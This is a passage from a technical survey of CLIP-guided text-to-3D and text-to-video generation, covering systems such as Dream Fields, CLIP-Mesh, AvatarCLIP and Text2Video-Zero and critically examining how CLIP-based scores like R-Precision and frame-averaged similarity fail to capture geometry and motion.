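The bumps that Text2Mesh produced without its network fit this explanation. Lee and Chang also repeated their augmentation test on the network grid and found it less noisy than the direct grid even with fewer augmentations.

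In Lee and Chang's comparison of the two grids, though, some of the network version's better geometry could come from its other settings rather than the network. It had four times the weight on the spherical prior and twice the weight on smoothness. At the settings they used to compare shapes, it also had a finer grid, with 160 points per side instead of 140, and no perspective tilt.

Still, the direct grid did much better than the one Jain and colleagues had tried, so strong safeguards can partly replace a network.

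D'Orazio and colleagues used a network in a similar way for flat images. Their network computes the colour at each position, and optimization mainly adjusts the layers that control coarse structure at first and those that control detail later. The method achieved a good FID of 72.5, but this was not due only to using a network, since each run starts from a network already fitted to a blurred photograph with a similar caption, and an extra loss pulls the result towards the embeddings of real photographs.

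### How much of Dream Fields was due to LiT?

Lee and Chang attribute most of the quality of Dream Fields' published results to LiT, an image-text model used instead of CLIP for some of them. When they ran Dream Fields with CLIP ViT-B/16, the objects were poor and often unrecognizable.

Their run differed from the published examples in render size and number of steps as well as in the encoder. It used renders of 168 by 168 pixels and 10,000 steps, because they could not get the TPU hardware for larger renders. Jain and colleagues made their figures at 252 by 252 pixels, and some of those runs were much longer. A run with ordinary CLIP at the larger size and full length would have been a fairer test.

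The Dream Fields paper compares three encoders on the same captions. LiT gave the sharpest objects, with the most detailed geometry and textures, while ViT-B/32 gave overly smooth and simplified ones. All three produced objects that reflected some part of the caption. At low resolution LiT did not improve R-Precision, perhaps because the CLIP model that did the ranking was trained on the same data as the CLIP model that guided the other objects. These results support the claim that LiT improved sharpness, but not the stronger claim that most of the quality came from it.

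It is also unclear which feature of LiT helped. LiT, or locked-image tuning, freezes a trained image encoder and trains only the text encoder to match it. Lee and Chang suggest that this tuning may produce better features for guidance. But Jain and colleagues used a variant that trains both encoders from scratch, as CLIP does, on 3.6 billion images instead of CLIP's 400 million and at 288 pixels per side instead of 224. If LiT was a better guide, its data and resolution are more likely causes than the tuning.

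More training data seems to help up to a point. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) optimized flat images against three ResNet-50 CLIP models, trained on 12 million, 15 million and 400 million captioned images. The model with the largest training set produced clearly better pictures. The training sets also differed in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

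The benefit of more training images is less obvious beyond 400 million. Lee and Chang tried two OpenCLIP encoders in their network grid, a ViT-B/32 trained on about 2 billion images and a ViT-B/16 trained on 400 million, and compared them with OpenAI's CLIP. No encoder was best across all the captions. Since the patch size changed along with the data, the coarser patches could have hidden the benefit of the larger collection.

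### Can augmentation make up for the encoder?

Lee and Chang conclude that the guidance model is the main limit. They argue that no augmentation can bring out the correct structure of an object if the model has not learned it. They also propose their system as a test for new image-text models, since the generated objects would show how much structure each model had learned.

The conditional claim is hard to dispute, but a bad object does not show that the encoder lacks the structure. The optimizer may simply have found an easier way to raise the score. Fort and Whitaker's experiment illustrates this. They wrote the picture as a sum of components $P_r$ at many resolutions $r$, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and optimized all of them at once:

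$$I=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

When many neighbouring pixels should change in the same direction, their gradients add up in the coarse components. The gradients of a fine adversarial pattern alternate in sign and mostly cancel there, so broad shapes develop faster than noise.

Optimizing the pixels directly produced an adversarial pattern. Adding augmentations and several encoders produced some structure but no coherent picture. Adding the components at different resolutions produced a recognizable scene. CLIP was still frozen, so the encoder already contained useful information that augmentation alone did not bring out. Fort and Whitaker still had to steer the optimizer away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to keep it from writing the caption into the picture.

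Changing the encoder can also help. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) compares ordinary CLIP with versions fine-tuned on images altered to fool them. When the optimizer maximized the score for a caption, ordinary CLIP produced mainly noise, while the fine-tuned versions produced clearly recognizable features. With averaging over augmented copies, ordinary CLIP also produced meaningful pictures, but those from the fine-tuned versions were still clearly better. These results are close to what Lee and Chang predicted.

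D’Orazio and colleagues list FID values for both strategies on COCO captions:

| Method | CLIP encoder | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, by Kazemi and colleagues | Frozen | 140.1 |
| Several resolutions, by Fort and Whitaker, one encoder | Frozen | 161.8 |
| Several resolutions, by Fort and Whitaker, three encoders | Frozen | 121.6 |
| Small network, by D’Orazio and colleagues | Frozen | 72.5 |
| EB-CLIP | Fine-tuned | 68.3 |
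| CLIPAG | Fine-tuned | 42.3 |
| EB-CLIP, larger encoder | Fine-tuned | 23.4 |
| Latent diffusion | Separate image generator | 23.3 |

The methods differ in many details, so small gaps between their scores mean little. The pixel method has a better FID than the single-encoder version of Fort and Whitaker's method, so the coherent example in their paper does not show how well their method works on average. But the fine-tuned encoders score better than the frozen ones, and the best of them nearly matches a diffusion model.

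The two EB-CLIP values are also relevant to the problem with ViT-L/14. With fine-tuning, the larger encoder guided generation far better than the smaller one, which suggests that a large encoder is not necessarily easy to fool. These scores are all for 2D images, though, and a method could score well on them without giving a 3D object a plausible back.

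## Scoring the results with CLIP, and what the scores missed

Most of the percentages given so far for Dream Fields and CLIP-Mesh are R-Precision scores. In this test, one image-text model ranked captions for objects generated with guidance from another image-text model. Lee and Chang used the same test to compare their grids with Dream Fields.

All three groups had few alternatives to scoring with CLIP. Researchers who reconstruct a real object can measure how far their surface is from the true one, and those who fit a radiance field to photographs can compare held-back photographs with renders from the same positions. Neither method works for a snail made of baguette, which has no scan or photographs. Jain and colleagues also had no varied collection of captioned 3D models to use instead.

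### The same objects under three encoders

Jain and colleagues made objects for the 153 COCO captions with three encoders, then used each encoder to rank the captions. They again took the test view from the held-out elevation of 45 degrees. The figures are R-Precision in percent.

| Guided by | Ranked by CLIP B/32 | Ranked by CLIP B/16 | Ranked by LiT B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (COCO photographs) | 77.1 | 79.1 | 75.2 |
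| CLIP B/32 | 86.6 (same encoder) | 74.2 | 42.8 |
| CLIP B/16 | 59.8 | 93.5 (same encoder) | 35.6 |
| LiT B/32 | 59.5 | 66.7 | 88.9 (same encoder) |

The photographs score about the same under all three encoders, but the objects' scores depend on which encoder ranks the captions. Objects guided by B/16 score 14 points above the photographs when B/16 ranks the captions and 17 points below them when B/32 does. The objects are the same in both cases, so only the ranking model can explain the reversal. For at least a third of the 306 objects, B/16 ranks the right caption first and B/32 does not.

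Much of the 93.5% must come from features that raise the score under B/16 and have little effect under B/32. An object made for a COCO caption might illustrate it more clearly than the photograph does, because the photograph shows a whole scene and the caption may mention only part of it. But that advantage should also have led B/32 to rank the objects above the photographs, and it did not. The features still raised the score when the camera elevation changed, so they were not patterns that worked only from the angles used in optimization.

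A held-out encoder's independence depends partly on its training data. B/32 and B/16 were trained on the same images, while LiT was trained on a different, larger collection. The B/16 objects reach 78% of the photographs' score under B/32 but only 47% under LiT. Some of their score under B/32 may therefore come from biases that both models acquired from the same data. But LiT also takes larger images as input, which may lower its scores for objects optimized at low resolution.

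The scores in the table also don't reliably show which objects looked best. The overly smooth objects guided by B/32 have the highest held-out score, ahead of the more detailed ones guided by LiT. A simple object may be easier to match to its caption than a detailed one.

### What happened in longer runs

To see how the gap between encoders develops, Jain and colleagues ran some optimizations for up to ten times the usual length, using 79 hand-written prompts. LiT guided the optimization, and CLIP B/32 ranked the captions against a view from a new elevation. The training loss kept improving, but held-out retrieval got worse after 5,000 to 10,000 iterations.

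This resembles ordinary overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones, except that here the object overfits to an encoder. Early in a run, most changes that raise the LiT score probably also make the object more recognizable to other encoders. Once the optimizer has used up those changes, it can still raise the score with features that only LiT responds to. Average transmittance stayed near its target throughout, so the decline did not come from scenes filling up or emptying out.

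The standard runs stopped at 10,000 iterations because of this decline, so B/32 was used to help set the stopping point and then to rank the captions for the finished objects. It was therefore not completely held out, although the effect is probably small because the prompts were different.

The right stopping point also depends on other settings, since the highest-scoring LiT-guided objects came from 20,000 iterations with larger renders. Jain and colleagues suggest using smaller crops and more varied camera elevations, distances and focal lengths to further reduce overfitting. CLIP-Mesh later varied all three camera settings.

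### Comparing the systems

Khalid et al. and Lee and Chang both reused the 153 captions and 45-degree test view from Dream Fields, so the results of all three can be compared. All the objects below were generated with guidance from CLIP B/16.

| System | Ranked by B/16 (%) | Ranked by B/32, held out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| (COCO photographs) | 79.1 | 77.1 |
| Dream Fields | 93.5 | 59.8 |
| CLIP-Mesh, without its embedding prior | 96.7 | 67.8 |
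| Lee and Chang's direct grid | 90.9 | 83.0 |
| Lee and Chang's network grid | 98.7 | 88.2 |

CLIP-Mesh's lead over Dream Fields is less secure than it looks. When the encoders are swapped, so that B/32 guides generation and B/16 ranks the results, CLIP-Mesh scores 75.8% and Dream Fields 74.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. In their ablation, Khalid and colleagues tested what appears to be the same version of CLIP-Mesh with one object per caption instead of two. It scored 62.7% under B/32, only three points above Dream Fields.

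Lee and Chang's lead over the photographs is too large to be chance, with 135 of the 153 captions right for their network grid and 118 for the photographs. The difference between the two encoders' scores also shrank, from 34 points for Dream Fields to about 10 for the network grid and 8 for the direct grid. A likely reason is that Lee and Chang scored 64 augmented copies of each render for the direct grid and 32 for the network grid, while Dream Fields scored a single crop. Scoring many altered copies should suppress features that work only for one encoder.

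But the shapes were often wrong. Every system Lee and Chang compared produced the wrong geometry for animals such as a cat and a zebra. The direct grid often produced unrealistic shapes, yet it scored six points higher than the photographs under the held-out encoder.

Scoring with a held-out encoder can reveal that an object has been tuned to the quirks of one network, but not faults that both networks miss. Two CLIP models trained on the same captioned images probably miss many of the same faults, so B/32 is not an independent test of objects guided by B/16. LiT would have been a stricter test, but Lee and Chang report scores only from the two CLIP models. Even LiT was trained on captioned web images, where an object's unseen back rarely affects which caption fits.

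### How a wrong shape can get the right caption

For $M$ objects, with $I_m$ the test render of object $m$ and $y_m$ its caption, R-Precision under encoder $E$ is

$$R_E=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\,s_E(I_m,y_m)>s_E(I_m,y)\ \text{for every other caption } y\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An object passes if its own caption scores higher than all the others, even by a tiny margin.

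Suppose the list has one caption about a zebra, and three systems each make an object for it. The first zebra is well formed. The second has an extra face on the back of its head, which the test view doesn't show. The third is a ball covered in stripes, with a zebra's face painted on every side. The CLIP similarities here are invented:

| Caption | Correct zebra | Zebra with two faces | Painted ball |
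|---|---|---|---|
| A zebra standing in the grass | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| A brown horse in a field | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| A vase of flowers on a table | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Result, if all other captions score lower | Pass | Pass | Pass |

All three systems get a perfect score. The ball has a lower similarity than the real zebra, but this doesn't affect the result because the test compares captions, not objects. The other 152 captions describe different scenes, and none describes a badly shaped zebra, so recognizing that the picture shows a zebra is enough to choose the right one.

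Adding captions such as "a zebra with two faces" to the list would help only if the encoder distinguished one face from two and the test view showed both faces. Jain and colleagues also note that CLIP encodes spatial relations poorly, so it may not detect misplaced parts. Removing the colours before ranking, as Poole and colleagues did for DreamFusion, tests the shape more directly.

### What R-Precision was good for

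R-Precision was still a reasonable choice in 2021. The main Dream Fields ablation contained 2,754 objects. An encoder can quickly rank the captions for that many renders, while a user study of the same size would have been slow and expensive. Because later papers reused the captions and the view, readers could also compare results across papers, which separate user studies would not have allowed.

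Scoring with CLIP also showed which safeguards mattered most. The two largest gains in that ablation came from random backgrounds and scene bounds, and both also appeared when LiT ranked the captions, at 18.5 and 11 points respectively. Random backgrounds also visibly reduced the haze in the pictures. Smaller gains are less reliable, since the new network's gain fell from 8 points with B/32 to 2 with LiT.

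Low scores are more informative than high ones. If CLIP matches an object to a caption about something else, the object probably has a visible fault, although even real photographs fail this test about a quarter of the time. The test could therefore separate poor systems from better ones, but it became much less useful once systems scored above the photographs.

### Human ratings and learned judges

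By 2025, researchers were collecting large sets of human ratings and training models to predict them. For *3DGen-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gathered 11,220 objects from 19 generative models and paid 47 trained annotators to compare them in pairs. The annotators watched three videos of each object turning through a full circle: one in colour, one without texture, and one of normal maps, in which colour shows which way each part of the surface faces. They voted separately on five criteria, including geometry plausibility, which covers floating fragments and repeated faces.

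Zhang and colleagues then measured how well automatic judges agreed with the annotators. For each pair, let $q$ be 1 if the annotators chose the left object and 0 if the right, and let $p$ be the probability the judge assigns to the left object. The agreement is the average of $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, which is 0.5 for a judge that always assigns $p=0.5$. The last column below gives Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking of nine text-to-3D systems and the annotators' ranking. Tau is 1 if the two rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

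| Judge | Agreement, all criteria | Agreement, geometry plausibility | Ranking of systems, all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.661 | 0.666 | 0.635 |
| GPTEval3D | 0.677 | 0.660 | 0.622 |
| 3DGen-Eval | 0.672 | 0.687 | 0.667 |
| 3DGen-Score | 0.725 | 0.729 | 0.711 |

GPTEval3D asks GPT-4V, a general model that accepts images, to compare two objects. Zhang and colleagues tested it on only 40 objects, so its small lead over CLIP is weak evidence that it judges better. They trained the other two judges on the annotators' votes. The agreement measure depends on confidence, so a judge that always favors the right object but gives it a probability of 0.6 scores only 0.6.

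CLIP did surprisingly well, especially at ranking whole systems. Its tau for geometry plausibility was 0.667, equivalent to ordering 30 of the 36 pairs of systems correctly, and 3DGen-Score did no better. One likely reason is that these systems did not generate their objects by maximizing a CLIP score. Thousands of steps spent raising CLIP similarity can turn it from a fair sign of quality into a misleading one.

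Another benchmark measures specific faults in the geometry. In *Towards Fine-Grained Text-to-3D Quality Assessment*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 129,600 ratings of 3,600 meshes from ten systems. Raters could rotate each mesh freely and scored it on twelve scales, including missing geometry, redundant geometry such as floating pieces, surface roughness, and authenticity, which penalizes extra faces and limbs. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the human ratings and the scores from three automatic methods, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

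| Judge | Average of 12 scales | Match to caption | Missing geometry | Redundant geometry | Roughness | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.532 | 0.561 | 0.520 | 0.475 | 0.509 | 0.492 |
| HyperScore | 0.809 | 0.794 | 0.822 | 0.800 | 0.863 | 0.772 |
| Rank2Score | 0.908 | 0.928 | 0.898 | 0.878 | 0.887 | 0.862 |

CLIP's weakest results were for redundant geometry and authenticity, the scales that cover floating pieces and repeated faces. Cui and colleagues found that most of the metrics they tested predicted texture quality better than geometric quality. They suggest this is because the metrics were trained mainly on images.

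Cui and colleagues developed the Rank2Score scoring model themselves, and its correlation of 0.908 is probably too optimistic for new kinds of objects. The test prompts were new, but the same ten systems had made the training and test meshes, so a model could do well partly by recognizing each system's typical look. When Cui and colleagues trained Rank2Score on one benchmark and tested it on another, the correlation fell to between 0.45 and 0.75. In three of the twelve combinations, Rank2Score did worse than the best scoring model that had not been trained on 3D ratings.

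Both Rank2Score and 3DGen-Score are built from CLIP encoders. Rank2Score starts from ViT-B/16, the encoder that guided most of the Dream Fields objects in the ablations, and takes six views of each mesh as input. CLIP's embeddings may therefore contain information about bad geometry that a simple comparison with the caption does not use. But training on the ratings changed the image encoder, so some of that information could have come from the training instead of the original CLIP.

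A learned metric can also fail when a system is optimized too strongly for it. Zhang and colleagues added the 3DGen-Score rating to the loss of MVDream, a diffusion-based text-to-3D system. A moderate weight on the rating reduced noise and improved textures, but with too large a weight, these benefits shrank and the objects began to collapse.

CLIP similarity is still used in evaluation. *Gen3DEval* (2025) calls it the most popular measure of how well an object fits its text, and reports that a vision-language model trained for the task does better. *ITS3D* (2025) computes it, averaged over 120 views, alongside GPTEval3D and a model of human preferences for images. Averaging over more views does not necessarily expose a repeated face, because an extra face raises the average if it makes the back view match the caption better.

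Other recent evaluations examine the shape more directly. *DreamCS* (2025) gave a multimodal model both colour images and normal maps to judge whether the shape was plausible, and had 30 people rate the meshes. In *Preference Score Distillation* (2026), 24 people compared structure separately from appearance, which was a useful check because the method uses an image-based preference score to guide generation.

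*AssetGen* (2026) reports a blind evaluation of 195 objects made from pictures instead of captions. The evaluators inspected each final mesh in an interactive viewer, after the program had reduced the number of triangles. Their geometry score averages eight ratings, including proportion, distortion, whether the parts connect properly, and how the triangles are arranged.

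## Video: optimizing frames and motion against CLIP

Generating video with CLIP as the main guide was a small and short-lived line of work. A handful of systems appeared in 2021 and 2022, and by the end of 2022 other groups were already training models on real video.

The CLIP-guided video systems adapted the loop used for 3D objects. They raise the CLIP score of many frames, where a 3D system raises the score of one object from many camera positions. All the views of a 3D object come from the same parameters $\theta$, so a change made for one camera also affects the others. Video frames lack this important constraint. They can be completely separate pictures, and the CLIP score does not connect them.

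### Optimizing one frame after another

*Towards Real-Time Text2Video via CLIP-Guided, Pixel-Level Optimization* (Schaldenbrand, Liu and Oh, October 2022) is the clearest example of optimizing video frames against CLIP. The program changes the pixels of each frame directly, without an image generator. The user gives a list of prompts and the number of frames for each. The first frame starts as random noise, and the program adjusts it until its CLIP embedding is close to that of the first prompt. Every later frame starts as a copy of the previous one with new noise added. The copy keeps objects in roughly the same places, and the noise stops the optimizer from getting stuck on the same picture.

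Let $x_t$ be frame $t$, $y_n$ the current prompt and $y_{n+1}$ the next one. With $d=1-s$ for the CLIP distance, the program minimizes the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}=w_n\,d(x_t,y_n)+w_{n+1}\,d(x_t,y_{n+1}),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{stable}}=w_c\,\|x_t-x_{t-1}\|_1$$

The first term measures how badly the frame matches the two prompts. The prompts' weights change linearly from frame to frame, so the next prompt gradually replaces the current one. The second term, which has a small weight $w_c$, sums the absolute pixel differences between this frame and the previous one. As in the 3D systems, the program augments each frame before CLIP encodes it.

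The two parts of the text term combine into a single target. If $e_t$ is the frame's embedding and $u_n$ and $u_{n+1}$ are those of the prompts, all scaled to length 1, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}=w_n+w_{n+1}-e_t\cdot(w_nu_n+w_{n+1}u_{n+1})$$

The target moves in a straight line from one prompt's embedding to the next. Halfway between "a man standing" and "a man sitting", the target might closely match either a picture of a man bending his knees or a picture of two men, one standing and one sitting.

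Each optimization step takes little computation because the gradient passes only through CLIP, not through a large image generator. Schaldenbrand and colleagues report generating 1 to 2 frames a second, compared with about five minutes per frame for Disco Diffusion (a CLIP-guided image generator), one minute for CogVideo (a model trained on video), and 17 seconds for animation tools built on the image generator Stable Diffusion. Their 60-frame examples, which last 2.5 seconds at the usual film rate of 24 frames a second, took about 100 seconds each. That is closer to 0.6 frames a second, so the reported speed may be for smaller frames or exclude some processing.

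The optimized frames were very noisy because the loss rewards suitable content but not a natural appearance. Schaldenbrand and colleagues trained a CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate one kind of picture into another without matched pairs, to turn the noisy frames into photographs. Its output did not look photographic, but it was smoother and had more realistic colours. Adding this network means the system is no longer guided purely by CLIP, although CLIP still determines the content of each frame.

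A temperature setting from 0 to 100 controls how much the video changes by setting both the weight $w_c$ and the amount of noise added between frames. Schaldenbrand and colleagues wrote the formula for this by hand after watching the effects. At low temperatures objects barely moved, and at high temperatures the whole scene changed. The temperature can't be used to select a particular motion, such as a man sitting down.

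The program can make frames of any shape at up to 720p, but high resolutions gave noisy, sparse pictures that matched the prompt less well than medium ones. The clean-up network did little to help. The paper describes the videos as "noisy and bizarre" and says users could not control their appearance. It leaves smoother motion to future work.

### Why the loss contains no motion

CLIP scores each frame as a still picture, so for a single caption the text loss depends on which frames the video contains but not on their order. The stability term compares neighbouring frames, but it measures only how much they differ.

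As an example with invented numbers, suppose the caption is "a man sits down" and five stills show the man standing, bending his knees, halfway down, nearly seated and seated. Their CLIP similarities to the caption are 0.24, 0.26, 0.27, 0.28 and 0.30, and any two stills differ by one unit for every step between them.

| Clip | Order of the stills | Average CLIP similarity | Total change between frames |
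|---|---|---|---|
| The man sits down | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.27 | 4 |
| The same stills in reverse | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.27 | 4 |
| The same stills shuffled | 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 | 0.27 | 11 |
| The last still, five times | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.30 | 0 |

In the second clip the man stands up, yet both terms have the same values as in the first. This holds for any video and its reversal, because the difference between two frames doesn't depend on which comes first. The stability term does penalize the shuffled clip, which jumps about.

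A video that repeats the single picture best matching the caption minimizes the complete objective. No video's average similarity to the caption can exceed that picture's, so repeating it gives the lowest possible text loss and also brings the stability term to zero. The videos moved anyway because the program added noise to each new frame and the prompts changed over time. The optimizer probably also had too few steps per frame to settle on one picture.

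The stability term also doesn't distinguish wanted motion from unwanted flicker. When the man bends his legs, thousands of pixels change, and shimmering wallpaper behind him can change just as many, so raising $w_c$ suppresses both.

A user can set the order of events in a video by writing two prompts, such as "a man standing" and then "a man sitting". CLIP still provides no information about how a body moves from one position to the other.

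### AvatarCLIP: a learned model of human movement

Two systems from earlier in 2022 avoided this problem by taking motion from recordings of people. Both animated 3D human figures, so they needed only a sequence of body poses rather than a new picture for every frame.

*AvatarCLIP* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes CLIP as "insensitive to sequential motions" because it was trained only on still images. The system builds a figure from one text describing its body shape and another describing its appearance, then animates it from a third.

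The program uses CLIP to choose a body from a list of 2,048 ready-made shapes. Adjusting the shape directly to raise the CLIP score had failed, and opposite descriptions such as "skinny" and "overweight" even changed the body in the same direction. The program then adds clothes and features by optimizing a network that represents the surface, using CLIP scores for both colour and textureless renders. Without the textureless renders, the surface was covered in random bumps. Another loss keeps the figure close to the chosen body. The program also changes the prompt to match the camera view, using "the face of Steve Jobs" for facial close-ups and "the back of Steve Jobs" for views from behind.

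Twenty-two people rated the geometry of these figures 4.46 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.47 for an adapted version of Dream Fields and 1.74 for Text2Mesh. Because the system was restricted to a human body, it could not make loose clothing such as a wide dress or a cloak.

To generate motion, the program first picks candidate poses. Hong and colleagues reduced the poses in AMASS, a large collection of recorded human movement, to 4,096 typical ones by grouping similar poses. CLIP compares a render of each with the caption, and the program keeps the five best matches. A separate network, trained on the AMASS recordings without captions, turns a code of 256 numbers into a sequence of 60 poses, and the program adjusts this code over 5,000 steps. Because the network was trained on real movement, most codes should produce movements a person could make.

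Let $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ be the candidate poses, best first, and $\Theta_1,\dots,\Theta_L$ the poses in the sequence. With $s_i$ for the CLIP similarity between pose $\Theta_i$ and the caption, the loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(1-\frac{i-1}{k}\Big)\min_j\|\theta_i-\Theta_j\|\;-\;\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\|\Theta_i-\Theta_{i+1}\|\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{i}{L}\,(1-s_i)$$

The first sum makes each candidate pose appear at any point in the sequence and gives the best candidates the most weight. The second sum rewards change between neighbouring poses, the opposite of the stability term in the pixel method. Hong and colleagues needed this reward because their motions otherwise came out too smooth.

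Only the last sum depends on the direction of time. Its weight rises from 1/60 for the first pose to 1 for the last, so the loss is lower when the poses that best match the caption come late. This suits "a man sits down", which ends with the man seated, and "raise both arms", one of the paper's examples. But this hand-written rule assumes that an action ends in its most typical pose. CLIP still scores one pose at a time, and an action that is most recognizable at its start could be generated in reverse.

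A simpler baseline shows what can happen without such a rule. It sorted the candidate poses by their CLIP similarity and filled in the movement between them. For "raise both arms", the result was the opposite of what the caption called for. Twenty people rated ten examples from each version for how well they matched the text and for overall quality:

| Version | Match to text (1–5) | Quality (1–5) |
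|---|---|---|
| Movement filled in between sorted poses | 3.01 | 2.78 |
| Motion network with an unweighted pose loss | 3.30 | 3.10 |
| Complete method | 3.84 | 3.55 |

The complete method still could not raise only the left arm, and it struggled with complex actions such as hugging or playing the piano.

### CLIP-Actor: a recording chosen by its label

*CLIP-Actor* (Kim, Kim and Oh, 2022) takes whole movements from BABEL, a library of recorded human motion with written labels, instead of generating them. It compares the user's prompt with the labels, retrieves the matching recording and then changes the figure's surface to suit the prompt.

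CLIP had difficulty with direction even in the retrieval step, which involved no images. For the prompt "a man walking backwards", its text encoder ranked the label "walking in place" above "walking backward". Kim and colleagues explain that the encoder was trained on captions of still images, where the two actions look alike. They therefore used CLIP only to make a shortlist, then used MPNet, a language model trained on text, to select "walking backward" from it.

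Adding MPNet raised the share of correct matches on pairs of similar sentences only slightly, from 91.9% to 92.2% in one setting and from 85.2% to 85.8% in another. But the sentences came from image descriptions, so few pairs probably differed only in the direction of a movement.

Once the program has a recording, it restyles the figure much as Text2Mesh does, with a colour and a small shift for each vertex. It learns the style on a body in a fixed pose and then applies it to every frame, so the clothes stay the same throughout the movement. The program uses CLIP to select the three frames that best match the prompt and optimizes the style on those. It treats the frames as extra views of the same person and ignores their order. Optimizing on only one frame produced spikes on the surface and unrealistic colours.

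In a study with 46 people, CLIP-Actor scored higher than Dream Fields and Text2Mesh on criteria including how well the motion matched the text. Neither of the other systems produces motion, so this result is weak evidence of how good the retrieved movements were.

### CLIP as a guide for image diffusion

Disco Diffusion, a 2021 program that built on work by Katherine Crowson, combined CLIP with an image diffusion model. CLIP's gradient pushes the picture towards the caption during denoising, while the diffusion model keeps it close to its training images. This reduces the noise that Schaldenbrand and colleagues had to clean up afterwards, but they argue it also restricts the content to what the generator has learned.

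Users could make animations by setting a camera movement, such as a slow zoom. The program applied that movement to each frame and used the result as the starting point for the next. The movement came from the user's settings, and CLIP again compared the caption with individual frames. This method can produce a convincing flight through a landscape, but moving the camera doesn't make a person in the scene perform an action such as sitting down.

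### Models trained on video

CogVideo (May 2022) and Make-A-Video (September 2022) both started from a text-to-image model and learned movement from real videos. CogVideo trained on captioned clips. Make-A-Video could use videos without captions because the image model already linked words to appearance, so the videos only had to show how things move. Make-A-Video appeared in the same month as DreamFusion, which replaced CLIP with a diffusion model for 3D objects.

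Training a model this way gives it information about the order of frames that CLIP lacks. If the training videos often show people sitting down in chairs, a frozen man or a jumbled sequence of poses is a poor prediction of what comes next.

CogVideo generated videos without CLIP. Make-A-Video used CLIP's text encoder to represent the caption, but it did not need to raise a CLIP score to produce its videos. Researchers could still use CLIP similarity to grade the finished videos from both systems.

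Training on video was expensive, so other researchers looked for ways to reuse image models. *Text2Video-Zero* (Movsisyan, Tadevosyan and colleagues, 2023) made short videos with Stable Diffusion without further training. Generating each frame from its own random noise produced frames that all matched the prompt but showed different objects in different places, so the method made two changes to connect the frames.

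First, all the frames start from the same partly denoised picture, in the compressed form that Stable Diffusion works with. For frame $k$, the program shifts this picture by

$$\delta^k=\lambda(k-1)\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is a fixed direction, diagonal by default, and $\lambda$ sets the speed. It then adds noise back, which leaves some freedom for objects to move. Second, the program changes the network's attention layers, which normally combine information from different parts of the same picture. In the new version, every frame takes this information from the first frame, so a panda keeps the same face and fur throughout. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to represent the prompt, but the method involves no CLIP score during generation.

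The caption does not affect the shift, which is the same for a panda walking down a street and a man sitting down. Any movement specific to the action has to come from the image model as it completes each frame.

Movsisyan and colleagues compared their videos with CogVideo's on 25 prompts and reported average CLIP scores of 31.19 for their method and 29.63 for CogVideo. They point out that their method scored higher even though CogVideo has 9.4 billion parameters and was trained on a large set of videos. But the score only measures how well the frames match the text, which image models are good at, and not the movement that CogVideo's training was meant to provide.

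Later the same year, *FlowZero* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to plan the movement. GPT-4 wrote a description of each frame, drew a box for each object and chose a direction and speed for the background. An image diffusion model then generated the frames. In one example, the sun was supposed to rise gradually, but its boxes in the first plan moved downwards. GPT-4 compared the coordinates with the prompt and corrected the plan. An average CLIP score could not have caught this mistake, because a rising sun and a setting sun give the same frames in opposite order. Lu and colleagues reported CLIP scores but added a study with 20 people because complex movement was hard to measure automatically.

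### What frame-averaged scores register

The usual CLIP score for a video with $T$ frames is the average over its frames:

$$\bar s=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s(x_t,y)$$

*SLVMEval* (2026) describes CLIP-based scoring as widely used for text-to-video systems. Its own version for long videos divides each video into shots, scores only the middle frame of each, and averages the scores. Even if CLIP could perfectly recognize actions from a single frame, the average would not reflect the order of the shots, because rearranging the scores doesn't change it.

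Scoring parts of a video separately recovers some information about time. *TPD* (2026) tests prompts that describe one scene followed by another. One score for the whole video can't show whether each scene appears when it should, so the evaluation compares only the late frames with the description of the early scene. A high score means the first scene has lasted too long. The score still doesn't depend on the order of frames within each part.

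Newer scoring models can process several frames together, so they could in principle detect their order. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that rate generated videos, along with two general models that accept images. The first test cut each of 1,000 videos with a lot of movement into six segments and rearranged them so that none stayed in place. A good scoring model should rate the original higher. Another test repeated some frames and dropped others, which made the movement stutter. A third compared the original with a video that a smaller generator made from the same prompt.

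| Judge | Original preferred to shuffled (%) | Original preferred to stuttering (%) | Original preferred to smaller generator's video (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 45.0 | 54.2 | 89.6 |
| VideoReward | 60.8 | 71.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.9 | 64.7 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.1 | 60.8 | 82.6 |
| People | 100 | 93 | 98 |

Guessing would give 50%. PickScore is the closest of these judges to the old method, since it is a CLIP model fine-tuned on people's choices between images and scores each frame separately. It was the best of the eleven models at recognizing the weaker generator in the third test, but it did slightly worse than guessing on shuffled videos. If it had scored every frame, each shuffled video would have tied with its original. Ties were rare, probably because it scored only a sample of the frames and shuffling changed which frames were sampled.

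Even the best score on shuffled videos, 60.8%, was far below people's. Using more frames raised the models' average by only 1.5 points, although VideoReward improved to 66.1%. Training helped much more. Li and colleagues trained two models on pairs of original and altered videos, including shuffled ones, and these models picked the original in 84.9% and 89.5% of shuffled pairs made from new prompts.

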